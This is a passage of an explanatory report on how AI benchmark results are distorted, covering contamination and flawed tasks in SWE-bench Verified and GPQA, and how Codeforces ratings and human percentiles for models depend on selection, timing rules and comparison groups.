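The most direct protection is to keep the questions secret. The ARC-AGI-2 results for Gemini 3 Deep Think come from what the ARC Prize Foundation calls a semi-private set of puzzles. The foundation doesn't publish them, so they can't be scraped from the web, but it has to send them to a vendor's computers to test a commercial model. The vendor could in principle record them, so the test still relies on the vendor's honesty.

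Another check is to compare a model's scores on the public and private parts of a test. When Scale AI introduced SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23% of the 731 public tasks and about 15% of the 276 tasks taken from companies' private code. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But private business software may also be harder to work on, and the scores alone can't separate that effect from contamination. To separate them, the test builder would have to divide similar tasks at random between the public and private parts.

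Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, such as the many errors that Epoch AI eventually found in FrontierMath.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of an existing test that uses bugs from public Python projects. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500. AI companies came to report scores on the test routinely in their launch announcements. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting its own scores and advised other companies to do the same.

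Progress had slowed by then, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these tasks, the project's own tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task is to improve how Pylint, a program that checks Python code, handles type hints. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. The remaining seven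 had other problems.

Despite these faults, which should have held scores down, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and the model included it on the grounds that hidden tests would check for new behaviour. A programmer who follows Django closely might also know this, so it is a borderline case of contamination, but the information still gave the model an advantage that had little to do with skill at fixing bugs.

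OpenAI then looked for contamination across the whole test. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the correct fix, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One AI judge rated how much each reply revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer in its questions. People reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published.

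All three models reproduced parts of some tasks from memory. Given only a task number and part of a sentence from the description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the Django developers had added. Gemini reproduced details of the bug report and the corrected line of code from a task number alone. The published example for Claude is weaker evidence. Claude reproduced a comment and a few lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the fix was to delete those lines, so a model working on the task would see them in the old version of the file.

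OpenAI's examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also reported evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it didn't publish the number of strongly contaminated tasks or estimate how many points the leak added to scores. OpenAI created the test and competes with the other two vendors, so it isn't a neutral judge, though its most detailed evidence was about its own model.

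Later scores support its conclusion. If 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's 2026 ranking, so it failed only 15 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82. Opus 5 may have remembered the original fixes or become good at guessing what a project's developers would do. Some of the tasks were probably also more solvable than the engineers thought, since the audit included tasks that o3 had solved on some runs. Only the last explanation is encouraging for a buyer who wants a model to fix bugs in private software.

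Epoch AI still runs the test but labels it "Flawed". The label follows the launch of Benchmark Reviews, a project to audit the quality of benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch AI blocks network access during the test and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the bug report, so a model can't look up the fix, but it can't delete what a model has already memorized. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks had errors. The 82 faulty tasks OpenAI found make up 16% of the set, and there may be more among the 362 tasks it didn't audit.

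OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The company's probe had found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, because so many of the new test's tasks were broken.

AI companies have begun to warn readers about memorisation on these tests. Ganhotra quotes a note beside OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5, "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and a footnote from Anthropic that its checks "flag a subset of problems" on three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra objects that the companies still report the scores, and that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task after either audit. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't recalculate a model's score using only the sound tasks.

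### What a rerun of GPQA Diamond can't show

Rerunning a public test can't reveal whether a model has memorised it. Suppose a model gets 80% of unseen questions right but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. Its expected score is 25% plus 80% of the remaining 75%, which is 85%. An independent evaluator who runs the same questions will also get about 85%, because the memorised answers are stored in the model.

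Epoch AI compared vendors' GPQA Diamond scores with its own, and the close agreement is good evidence that the vendors reported what they measured. It doesn't show whether the models had already seen the questions, because a leak would affect both scores equally. Epoch AI itself cautions that the comparison wouldn't capture systematic biases in its method. A rerun can expose contamination only if it happens during the test and the second evaluator blocks the model's access to the source of the answers.

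GPQA is more exposed than Codeforces because it has no new rounds. Epoch AI points out that every program that runs the test uses the same questions and answers. GPQA's creators tried to protect them with a password on the file, a canary string and a request not to post examples online. Despite that request, the quantum question appears in plain text in the public documentation of Inspect Evals.

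Nobody outside the companies knows how much memorized questions have raised scores. Near the top of the scale, the effect depends heavily on which questions a model has memorized. To go from 90% to 95%, it would need to have memorized half the test if those questions were a typical mix, but only ten questions if it would otherwise have gotten all of them wrong.

GPT-5.1 scored far lower in the Inspect Evals run, which very probably had thinking off, than at high reasoning effort. This is some evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had stored the answers shouldn't have needed to think to reach them. Memorisation could still have had a smaller effect, since thinking can also help a model remember, as it did when GPT-5.2 recalled the Django release notes.

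It is easier to check whether a model found the answers online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues examined AI systems that search the web while answering GPQA and two other tests. For about 3% of the questions, the systems found the test and its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. On GPQA Diamond, 3% would be about six questions, so blocking the site would mean about one fewer right answer.

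When Google ran Deep Think with search on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked sites that might contain test answers, including Hugging Face. It hasn't published the full list, so outsiders can't check it for gaps. Epoch AI warns that such lists need constant updating because copies of a test can appear anywhere. Vendors can avoid the problem on GPQA Diamond by running it without tools, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.1.

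## How a Codeforces rating is calculated for a model

A person earns a Codeforces rating by entering rated contests. The rules don't let a model do this, because Codeforces banned AI tools from rated rounds on 14 September 2024, even for people taking part out of competition. The site can't check compliance and doesn't enforce the ban, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI use among competitive programmers. Vendors instead rate their models with simulated contests, as OpenAI was already doing before the ban. They give the model problems from past contests, work out where it would have finished among the contestants, and calculate the rating that matches that place.

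Ratings calculated this way have risen quickly. OpenAI estimated 1,673 for o1 and 2,724 for an early version of o3. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 3,455 in February 2026, according to dhuamanilu (2026), a Codeforces user who quoted the figure from Google's launch. In September 2026 DeepSeek reported 3,471 in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The ten highest-rated people on Codeforces ranged from 3,413 to 3,792 in April 2026. But the three companies used different rules, and a change of rules can move a rating by hundreds of points.

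### From a place in the ranking to a rating

In the Elo system, the chance that contestant A finishes ahead of contestant B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A finishes ahead of B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. A contestant with a 400-point lead finishes ahead about 91% of the time.

To rate a model, the evaluator uses this formula in reverse. It guesses a rating for the model, calculates each person's chance of finishing ahead of the model at that rating, and adds up the chances to get the number of people expected to finish ahead. A higher guess makes this number smaller. The evaluator adjusts the guess until the expected number equals the number of people who did finish ahead.

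Suppose five people with ratings from 1,500 to 2,700 enter a contest:

| Person's rating | Chance of beating a model rated 2,580 | Chance of beating a model rated 2,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 67% | 93% |
| 2,400 | 26% | 70% |
| 2,100 | 6% | 30% |
| 1,800 | 1% | 7% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Expected number ahead | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The model's rating is about 2,580 if one person finishes ahead of it and about 2,250 if two do, so finishing one place lower reduces its rating by 330 points.

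In a real contest with a thousand people, one place in the middle of the ranking changes the model's rating by only a few points, but one place near the top still changes it a lot. Lowering the model's rating by 120 points doubles each person's odds of beating it, so it can at most double the expected number of people ahead. Going from one person ahead to two therefore lowers the model's rating by at least 120 points, whoever else is in the contest.

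The sum in the equation should equal the number of people ahead of the model, which is its rank minus one, but some papers set it equal to the rank itself. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) prints the equation this way and credits it to CodeElo, a public benchmark built from Codeforces contests. In the example, a model in second place would then get a rating of 2,250 instead of 2,580. The error lowers ratings and matters most for the best models.

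No finite rating fits a first-place finish, because nobody is ahead of the winner but the sum never falls to zero. The evaluator has to adopt a convention, such as counting one person as ahead. Counting half a person instead would raise the winner's rating by at least 120 points.

OpenAI avoids most of this by fitting one rating to all its contests. It chooses the rating that makes the observed results most likely, and gives each contest equal weight regardless of how many people entered. For a single contest, this gives the same equation if each person counts as a separate opponent. Across several contests, one first place doesn't produce an infinite rating, because the other results keep it finite. OpenAI checked that its method recovers the known ratings of human contestants.

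### What OpenAI counted as solved

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* has an appendix listing o3's results on every problem used to calculate its 2,724 rating. OpenAI used 12 contests open to the top division, held between December 2023 and August 2024. It left out one other contest because it contained an interactive problem, in which the contestant's program exchanges messages with the judge's program, which made it inconvenient to grade. Models tend to be bad at such problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini fell to around 1,500 on them. However, leaving out one contest in 13 probably made little difference to o3's rating.

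o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem. OpenAI ranked them with a scoring function it had trained to recognise promising programs, then submitted up to ten. It counted the problem as solved if any submission passed the full set of tests.

Problem 1916 E, from a contest on 30 December 2023, shows how much the ranking can help. Only six of o3's 1,162 programs were correct, so ten picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. The scoring function ranked a correct one first, so o3 got credit for solving the problem with no failed attempts.

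The 12 contests had 102 problems in total. Adding up the results in OpenAI's appendix gives the number that o3 would have solved under different rules:

| Programs submitted for each problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One at random | about 46 |
| Ten at random | about 62 |
| The scoring function's first choice | 62 |
| The scoring function's ten best | 73 |

The scoring function found a correct program for 73 of the 79 problems where at least one of the 1,162 programs was correct. Submitting only its top-ranked program did as well as submitting ten picked at random, so the allowance of ten submissions was less generous than it sounds.

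The 2,724 rating is therefore for o3 combined with the scoring function and enough computing power to write about 118,500 programs for 12 contests. Asking o3 for one program is closer to the rule in the first row of the table. OpenAI didn't publish o3's rating under that rule.

OpenAI published Codeforces ratings with and without selection of programs for o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Without any selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1,807. The rating rose to 2,092 when OpenAI rejected every program that failed the public example tests, and to 2,214 with its complete selection method.

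In the complete method used at the olympiad, the model first wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It also wrote 256 random test inputs, and OpenAI grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. OpenAI then scored the groups with a learned scoring function and the test results, and submitted the best program from the best group.

Selection added 407 points to o1-ioi's Codeforces rating, three times its 134-point lead over the ordinary o1 before selection. Some of that gain fairly counts towards the model's score. Human contestants run the examples before they submit, and a programmer using a model can easily do the same, so the rating of 1,807 before selection probably underestimates what a careful user would get. But few users would generate thousands of programs and sort them into groups.

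### Whether speed explains the rating

Codeforces contestants get fewer points for a problem the later they solve it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced an initial rating of 2,727 for o3 without explaining how it had treated solving time. In response, the Codeforces user raoxj calculated that a model could reach 2,727 through speed, without solving any problem of that difficulty.

People usually solve the hardest problems they can manage late in the contest, when those problems are worth less than 60% of their full points. By raoxj's estimate, a solution in a three-hour contest earns about 80% of the points after an hour and a quarter and 60% after two and a half hours. A model might solve the same hard problem in the first minute and get nearly all the points.

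For eight recent contests, raoxj looked up the score of the person whose performance was closest to 2,727. raoxj then assumed that a model solves the problems in order, each on the first attempt and within a minute. In Codeforces Round 990, the score to match was 2,492 points. The model could reach it by solving the first two problems and having an 83% chance of solving the third, which was rated only 2,100 in difficulty.

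Codeforces sets these difficulty ratings so that a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving the problem. In the three contests for only the top division, the model needed to solve problems rated up to 1,700 every time and have a good chance of solving one rated between 2,100 and 2,400. raoxj concluded that a model with a rating of 2,727 might reason about as well as a person rated 2,200 to 2,300. Adding one failed submission per problem raised the success rates the model needed but didn't require it to solve harder problems.

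The arithmetic behind this speed advantage is sound, but OpenAI's 2025 paper describes a rule that removes most of it. OpenAI had given people little reason to assume such a rule. For each problem o3 solved, it received the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. If the median person got 60% of the points, so did o3, even if it had finished in seconds. OpenAI reports that o3 would have received a higher rating based on its real thinking times, assuming a very large number of chips working in parallel.

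The rule may even lower a strong model's score on easy problems. Nearly everyone solves those, so the median time is that of an average contestant, and a person rated 2,700 would be faster. The rule is more favorable to the model on the hardest problems, because the few people who solve them tend to be the best in the contest.

The per-problem results are also evidence that o3 didn't owe its rating to speed. The 12 contests had 35 problems with a difficulty of 2,700 or more, and o3 solved 11 of them, including one rated 3,400. By the definition of difficulty, a person with o3's rating of 2,724 should solve five or six of them. o3 also failed a problem rated 2,000, so its ability was more uneven than a typical person's. Its success on hard problems depended on selecting from 1,162 programs, but not on how quickly it wrote them.

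The speed objection still applies to other ratings. CodeElo, for example, doesn't deduct points from a model for time, although its human competitors did lose points for time. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that assuming instant answers adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating.

### Other rules for the same kind of rating

CodeElo differs from OpenAI's method in other ways too. It checks each program by submitting it to Codeforces, which runs the official hidden tests. A model gets eight tries at each problem, and the benchmark leaves out Division 1, the contests for the strongest players.

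DeepSeek follows OpenAI's timing rule but not its selection method. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it used the 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held from May to November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and DeepSeek drew ten at random and shuffled them. It calculated the model's rating in each contest as an average over all possible draws and orders, then averaged the 14 ratings. Experts wrote the tests that decided whether a program was correct. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it rates a first place, which matters because the model should sometimes finish first.

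DeepSeek calculates a rating of 3,348 for V4-Pro, the larger V4 model. This is closer to what a user would get than a rating based on the best ten of 1,162 programs, because no scoring function picks the best ones. It still assumes that someone can submit up to ten programs and learn which one is right.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a different mix again, with 40 contests from Divisions 1 and 2, up to eight submissions per problem and a deduction for the expected number of failures. It reports results with and without Python, so readers can at least see what the tool contributes.

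Google DeepMind gives the least information about the conversion. Deep Think had one attempt at each of the 222 problems and, as dhuamanilu notes, no tools. These conditions are strict, but Google doesn't explain how it turned the results into a rating or whether time affected the rating.

Google also included only problems with an estimated difficulty above 1,500 on clist.by, a website that lists programming contests. A contestant's place depends on their score on all the problems, including the easy ones. Google may have assumed that Deep Think would solve the easy ones, or it may have calculated the rating from the difficulty of the problems, without using places. In the second case, the rating would depend mainly on a few very hard problems, because a model this strong solves nearly all the others. If 20 problems were close to the model's level, the rating's standard error would be roughly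 80 points.

| Rating or benchmark | Problems | Attempts per problem | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 12 contests open to Division 1 | Ten, chosen from 1,162 | Median human score |
| CodeElo | Contests outside Division 1 | Eight | No deduction |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 14 Division 1 contests | Ten, drawn from 32 | Median human score |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 222 problems rated above 1,500 | One | Not stated |
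| LiveCodeBench Pro | Individual problems of known difficulty | One in the main results | Ignored |

In an outside test, *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 contests and calculated ratings by CodeElo's method. On their own, all three models scored between 2,700 and 2,850, which puts V4-Pro about 500 to 650 points below DeepSeek's figure of 3,348. DeepSeek's figure isn't necessarily wrong, because the contests, the number of attempts and the rating method all differed, and the thinking settings may have differed too. But a rival's 2,850 from one source and DeepSeek's 3,348 from another could describe equally good models.

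When Li and colleagues put the same models into software that plans, writes tests and tries to break its own solutions, their ratings rose above 3,000. The paper's claim that the contests took place after the models' training cut-offs is doubtful. It used rounds 952 to 963, and OpenAI's appendix dates the later round 969 to 30 August 2024, well over a year before any of these models came out.

### Two ratings for o4-mini

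OpenAI reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini in April 2025. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues tested the model at its high reasoning setting and got 2,116. They ran it without tools and with one attempt per problem, whereas OpenAI had given it several attempts and a terminal where it could run its programs.

The rating method in LiveCodeBench Pro was different as well. It doesn't place the model among the contestants. It uses the difficulty rating d of each problem and assumes that a model with rating r solves it with probability

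1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

The evaluators start with a rough assumption about how good the model is, then choose the rating that best fits which problems it solved and which it failed. Speed does not affect the rating. o4-mini solved 83.1% of the problems rated up to 2,000 and 53.5% of those rated from 2,000 to 3,000, but none of those rated above 3,000.

To measure how extra attempts affect the rating, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave the model up to ten tries. They used the medium setting because the high one was too expensive, at about $200 for each pass through the problems. The rating rose from 1,793 with one try to 2,334 with ten.

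The formula makes a gain of this size unsurprising. A model has about a 9% chance of solving a problem rated 400 points above it in one attempt. With ten independent attempts, the chance would be 61%, the same as for a single attempt by a model rated about 480 points higher. The equivalent gain is larger on easier problems and approaches 400 points on harder ones. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but a rating based on ten tries still isn't comparable to one based on a single try.

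With ten tries, o4-mini's rating at the medium setting was still 385 points below OpenAI's figure. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues conjecture that tools account for most of the remaining gap. A model with a terminal can fix errors that stop its program from running, check the examples, and compare its solution with a slow but reliable one on small inputs. They noticed that o4-mini wrote unusually many programs that wouldn't compile, which would fit its having learned to depend on a terminal. But they didn't measure its rating with tools, so the explanation is untested.

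The reasoning setting, rather than tools, could explain much of the gap. With one try, o4-mini's rating was 323 points higher at the high setting (2,116) than at the medium one (1,793). If OpenAI used the high setting for its 2,719, comparing that score with the 2,334 at the medium setting overstates the effect of tools. Differences in rating method and contests also contribute an unknown amount. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating fell from above 2,300 to about 1,900 over the period they covered, possibly because problem setters had started choosing tasks that are difficult for AI models.

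### How much the rating moves

Zheng, Dong and colleagues varied one condition at a time to measure its effect on the ratings of five models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek V3.1. They collected 37 contests from 2025 and used eight for the experiments, two from each of Codeforces' four divisions.

They first changed the order in which a model's programs were submitted. Suppose a model writes three programs for a problem and one is correct. It gets no penalty if it submits the correct one first, but is penalized for two failures if it submits that one last. The largest difference between the best and worst order was 394 points, for Alibaba's Qwen3 in one Division 2 contest. The average effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek V3.1 it was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. An evaluator can remove the effect by averaging over random orders, as DeepSeek does.

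The choice of division made a bigger difference. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rating of 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a gap of 1,122 points. Division 4 has the easiest contests, but each rating rests on only two contests, so a single extreme result may explain the lower one. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2,054 in Division 1 with a standard deviation of 1,352, which implies ratings of about 1,100 in one contest and 3,010 in the other.

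Ratings also changed when the researchers ran the same model again. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 over the eight contests on its first run and 1,483 on its third, a difference of 349 points. Kimi K2's rating varied by only 29 points. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another. That one problem changed its rating for the contest by 1,348 points.

These results are good evidence that a rating from one or two contests means very little, but they don't show that a rating from 12 or 14 is equally unstable. If a model's rating typically varied by 400 points from one contest to the next, the average of two contests would have a standard error of about 280 points, and the average of 12 about 115. An error of 115 points would still make the 123-point gap between DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash uncertain, unless the two models were tested on the same contests.

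The study has other weaknesses. An AI model wrote most of the tests that decided whether a program was correct, and tests that miss a rare case would give credit to faulty programs. The researchers also dropped contests with problems they couldn't check automatically, and their version of the rank equation distorts ratings near the top. LiveCodeBench Pro, which bases ratings on problem difficulty, found smaller differences between types of contest. For example, o4-mini's rating ranged from 1,840 to 2,235, a spread of 395 points.

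Zheng, Dong and colleagues also note that DeepSeek reported a rating of 2,029 when it released its R1 model, and later listed the same version at 1,530. The researchers don't identify the cause, though a change of contests could explain it. In LiveCodeBench Pro, R1 had a rating of 1,442, closer to the later figure. A newer model's improvement over R1 would look 499 points larger with the second figure than with the first.

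### Contests entered live

A live contest settles some of these questions, because the model has the same time limit as the human contestants and nobody has to estimate how fast it would have been. OpenAI's o1-ioi took part in the 2024 informatics olympiad, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points out of 600. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average, so selection helped there as well.

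*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an AI system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points at the 2026 olympiad, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system worked during the competition, with the same time limits, submission platform and internet restrictions as the students.

The live result came from a single run with adaptations made for the event. In later runs with the developers' standard method, the average score was 13.68 points lower, or about 522, still higher than the best person's. The olympiad doesn't produce a Codeforces rating or reward speed the way Codeforces does. But the result makes it much more plausible that the best systems of 2026 belong near the top of the human ranking, whatever exact rating a simulated contest gives them.

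## What it means to beat a given share of people

AI companies often convert a Codeforces rating into a percentile, because "better than 89% of competitors" is easier to understand than "1,673". But a percentile depends as much on the model as on the comparison group, which announcements seldom describe. The same rating can be at the 11th percentile of one group of Codeforces users and the 31st of another.

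### Two groups of Codeforces users

OpenAI's comparison group was the "active participants" on the site's global leaderboard, according to the appendix of *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, the paper that introduced the CodeElo benchmark, used the public ratings of all human participants in November 2024. The two groups give these percentiles for OpenAI's models:

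| Model | Rating | Percentile given by OpenAI | Percentile among all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | 31st |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th | 92nd |
| o1-ioi without selection | 1,807 | 93rd | 95th |
| o1-ioi with full selection | 2,214 | 98th | above 99th |

The gap is 20 points for GPT-4o, 1 point for o1-preview and 3 points for o1. If the larger group simply contained more weak players, o1-preview's percentile should have risen by several points too.

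This is probably because many people try the site once or twice and leave. Until 2020, newcomers started at 1,500 and usually lost points at first, so those who left early mostly have ratings a little below 1,500. That year MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, changed the rating shown for new accounts so that it starts at 0, reaches roughly 500 after one contest and takes six contests to settle. People who left early under the new rule therefore have ratings around 400.

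Both clusters appear in the table Quan and colleagues published. About 13% of all participants have ratings between 348 and 437. Another 11% are between 1,365 and 1,448, about twice as many as in a range of the same width just above 1,000.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose 63% of all participants resemble OpenAI's group, 24% are newer abandoned accounts rated below 808, and 13% are older ones rated between 1,258 and 1,673. These are the shares that reproduce the percentiles for GPT-4o and o1-preview. They also put a rating of 1,673 at the 93rd percentile and 1,807 at the 96th, within half a point of the exact positions in the table. For o1-preview, the newer accounts raise the percentile about as much as the older ones lower it.

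OpenAI doesn't define "active". *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles* (123gjweq2, 2024) counted 89,352 people who had entered at least six contests and competed in the previous six months. Their average rating was 1,205, with a standard deviation of 378. GPT-4o's 808 is about one standard deviation below that average, and if ratings followed a bell curve, about 15% of people would score lower. OpenAI's 11% is close to this, so OpenAI probably left out most people who had entered only one or two contests.

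Regular contestants are the better comparison group, because you can't tell much about how well someone programs from one contest they abandoned. But most programmers never enter such contests, so regular contestants aren't a sample of programmers in general, and GPT-4o's 11th percentile wasn't evidence that 89% of programmers were better than it.

Near the top, people with nearly the same percentile can differ greatly in skill. OpenAI put an early version of o3 at the 99.8th percentile, which would still leave about 180 people ahead of it in a group of 89,352. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants, but found that the very best people solved over 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, while o3 solved 73 of 102 (72%).

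### The same system at the olympiad

With full selection, o1-ioi reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), it reached the 49th. The olympiad has a much stronger field and different rules, and either difference could have lowered its percentile.

Countries choose their informatics olympiad teams of up to four people through national competitions. The 2026 olympiad had nearly 400 contestants from over 90 countries and regions, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

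The two percentiles could reflect the same level of skill, because the olympiad has a stronger field. If 2% of the 89,352 regular Codeforces contestants are better than o1-ioi, that is about 1,800 people. In an olympiad with 350 contestants, a system at the 49th percentile finishes behind about 180, and all of them could easily be among those 1,800.

The contests also have different rules. The olympiad gives points for solving part of a problem and allows 50 submissions, compared with ten in OpenAI's simulated Codeforces contests. The olympiad's rules seem more generous, but its human contestants benefit from them too.

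OpenAI also published a result for o1-ioi with a looser submission limit, compared against the same contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14 points instead of 213, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants receive gold, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, so the looser limit would have moved the system from the 49th percentile to about the 92nd. The higher figure isn't a fair ranking, because no human contestant gets 10,000 submissions. It suggests that o1-ioi had written many good programs but couldn't tell which ones were good.

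Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LiveOIBench*, come closer to isolating the effect of who is competing. Its 403 problems come from 72 contests held by 14 informatics olympiads between 2023 and 2025. They compared each model's points with the official results to get a percentile. They also matched contestants to their Codeforces accounts and used the contestants' ratings to calculate a rating for the model.

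On average, GPT-5 beat 81.76% of the olympiad contestants, and its rating of 2,414 is above the 99th percentile of all Codeforces participants. Both percentiles come from the same programs, marked under the same rules, so the difference is mostly due to the people in each group. The rating is less certain than the olympiad percentile because the researchers skipped contestants whose accounts they couldn't identify with confidence.

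For each problem, the researchers generated eight programs and kept the one with the highest score, so the model didn't have to pick its own best attempt. In an olympiad like the IOI, this is less of an advantage than it seems, because contestants can submit 50 times and keep their best result on each part of a problem.

The average also doesn't show how uneven GPT-5's results were. It reached gold medal level, roughly the top 10% of contestants, in half of the contests. If it averaged the 95th percentile in those, it averaged only about the 69th in the other half. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, at high reasoning effort, reached gold medal level just as often but beat only 73% of contestants on average.

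A newer OpenAI system did much better at the 2025 olympiad. It finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, under the same time and submission limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. That put it at the 98th percentile, the same as o1-ioi on Codeforces, but against a far stronger group.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan. It scored 8,300 points, and the best human finalist scored 4,300. This was an exhibition match at an event OpenAI sponsored, but the finalists worked on the same problems at the same time. First place in this small field of finalists is stronger evidence that AI can outperform the best competitive programmers than any percentile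 of Codeforces users.

Ultra-CC also outscored the winner of the 2026 informatics olympiad, though its developers call the run unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, has since reported in *IOI* (2026) that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the problems from three olympiads, including the 2026 one. Full marks in 2026 were 600 points, about 102 more than the human winner got.

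Vals AI gave the models no internet access and no score feedback while they worked. Human contestants see the score of each submission, so in that respect the models worked under harder conditions. These models are ahead of 100% of the olympiad's contestants, so a percentile can no longer show which model is better or how far ahead of the contestants they are.

### Casual entrants and repeat candidates

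People already disputed the comparison group before reasoning models like o1 appeared. In December 2023 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests, had reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces. The percentile was its average standing among the entrants in 12 contests, each of which had more than 8,000. For each problem, AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs and submitted at most ten.

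One objection is that many entrants are casual. Someone who solves the easiest problem and leaves after 20 minutes still counts as beaten. Suppose a system finishes ahead of 8,500 of a contest's 10,000 entrants, which puts it at the 85th percentile. If 3,000 of those it beat were barely trying, it beat 5,500 of the 7,000 serious contestants, which puts it at the 79th percentile among them.

The other objection is that Google DeepMind used Division 2 rounds and rounds that combine Divisions 1 and 2, but none for Division 1 alone. Only people rated up to 2,100 can officially take part in Division 2, according to Quan and colleagues, so the strongest players are missing from those rankings. If 300 of them joined the contest in the example and all beat the system, it would fall from the 85th percentile to about the 83rd. Their absence would matter much more for a system near the 99th percentile.

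Both objections are reasonable, but they understate how strong contest entrants are. In DeepMind's 2022 paper on the original AlphaCode, the system did better than about 46% of entrants, but its estimated rating of 1,238 was higher than those of about 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. Regular players count in every contest they enter but only once in a list of recent users, so they make up a larger share of entrants. AlphaCode 2 would probably have ranked above the 85th percentile against recent users, so Google DeepMind didn't choose the most flattering group available.

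The best-known correction of an AI percentile concerns the American bar exam, which law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated exam. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had done better than 90% of lawyers.

Eric Martínez re-examined the claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). That figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates are repeating the exam after failing in July, and they score well below the usual average. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 was at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed.

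GPT-4 did worse on the essays, where Martínez put it at about the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 15th of those who passed. Martínez reproduced its score on the multiple-choice part but questioned how the essays had been marked, so the total of 298 may be wrong. Even if it is right, GPT-4's overall percentile is 42 points lower among people who passed than among the February candidates. The people who passed are much closer to the group readers had in mind, since they had qualified or were about to.

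### Human scores on GPQA

GPQA Diamond scores don't come with percentiles. Vendors compare them with an average for human experts, often under the label "PhD level". At least four such averages are in circulation:

| Human score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Specialists who checked GPQA | The whole collection |
| 74% | The same people, leaving out clear mistakes they later recognised | The whole collection |
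| About 81% | The same people | Diamond only |
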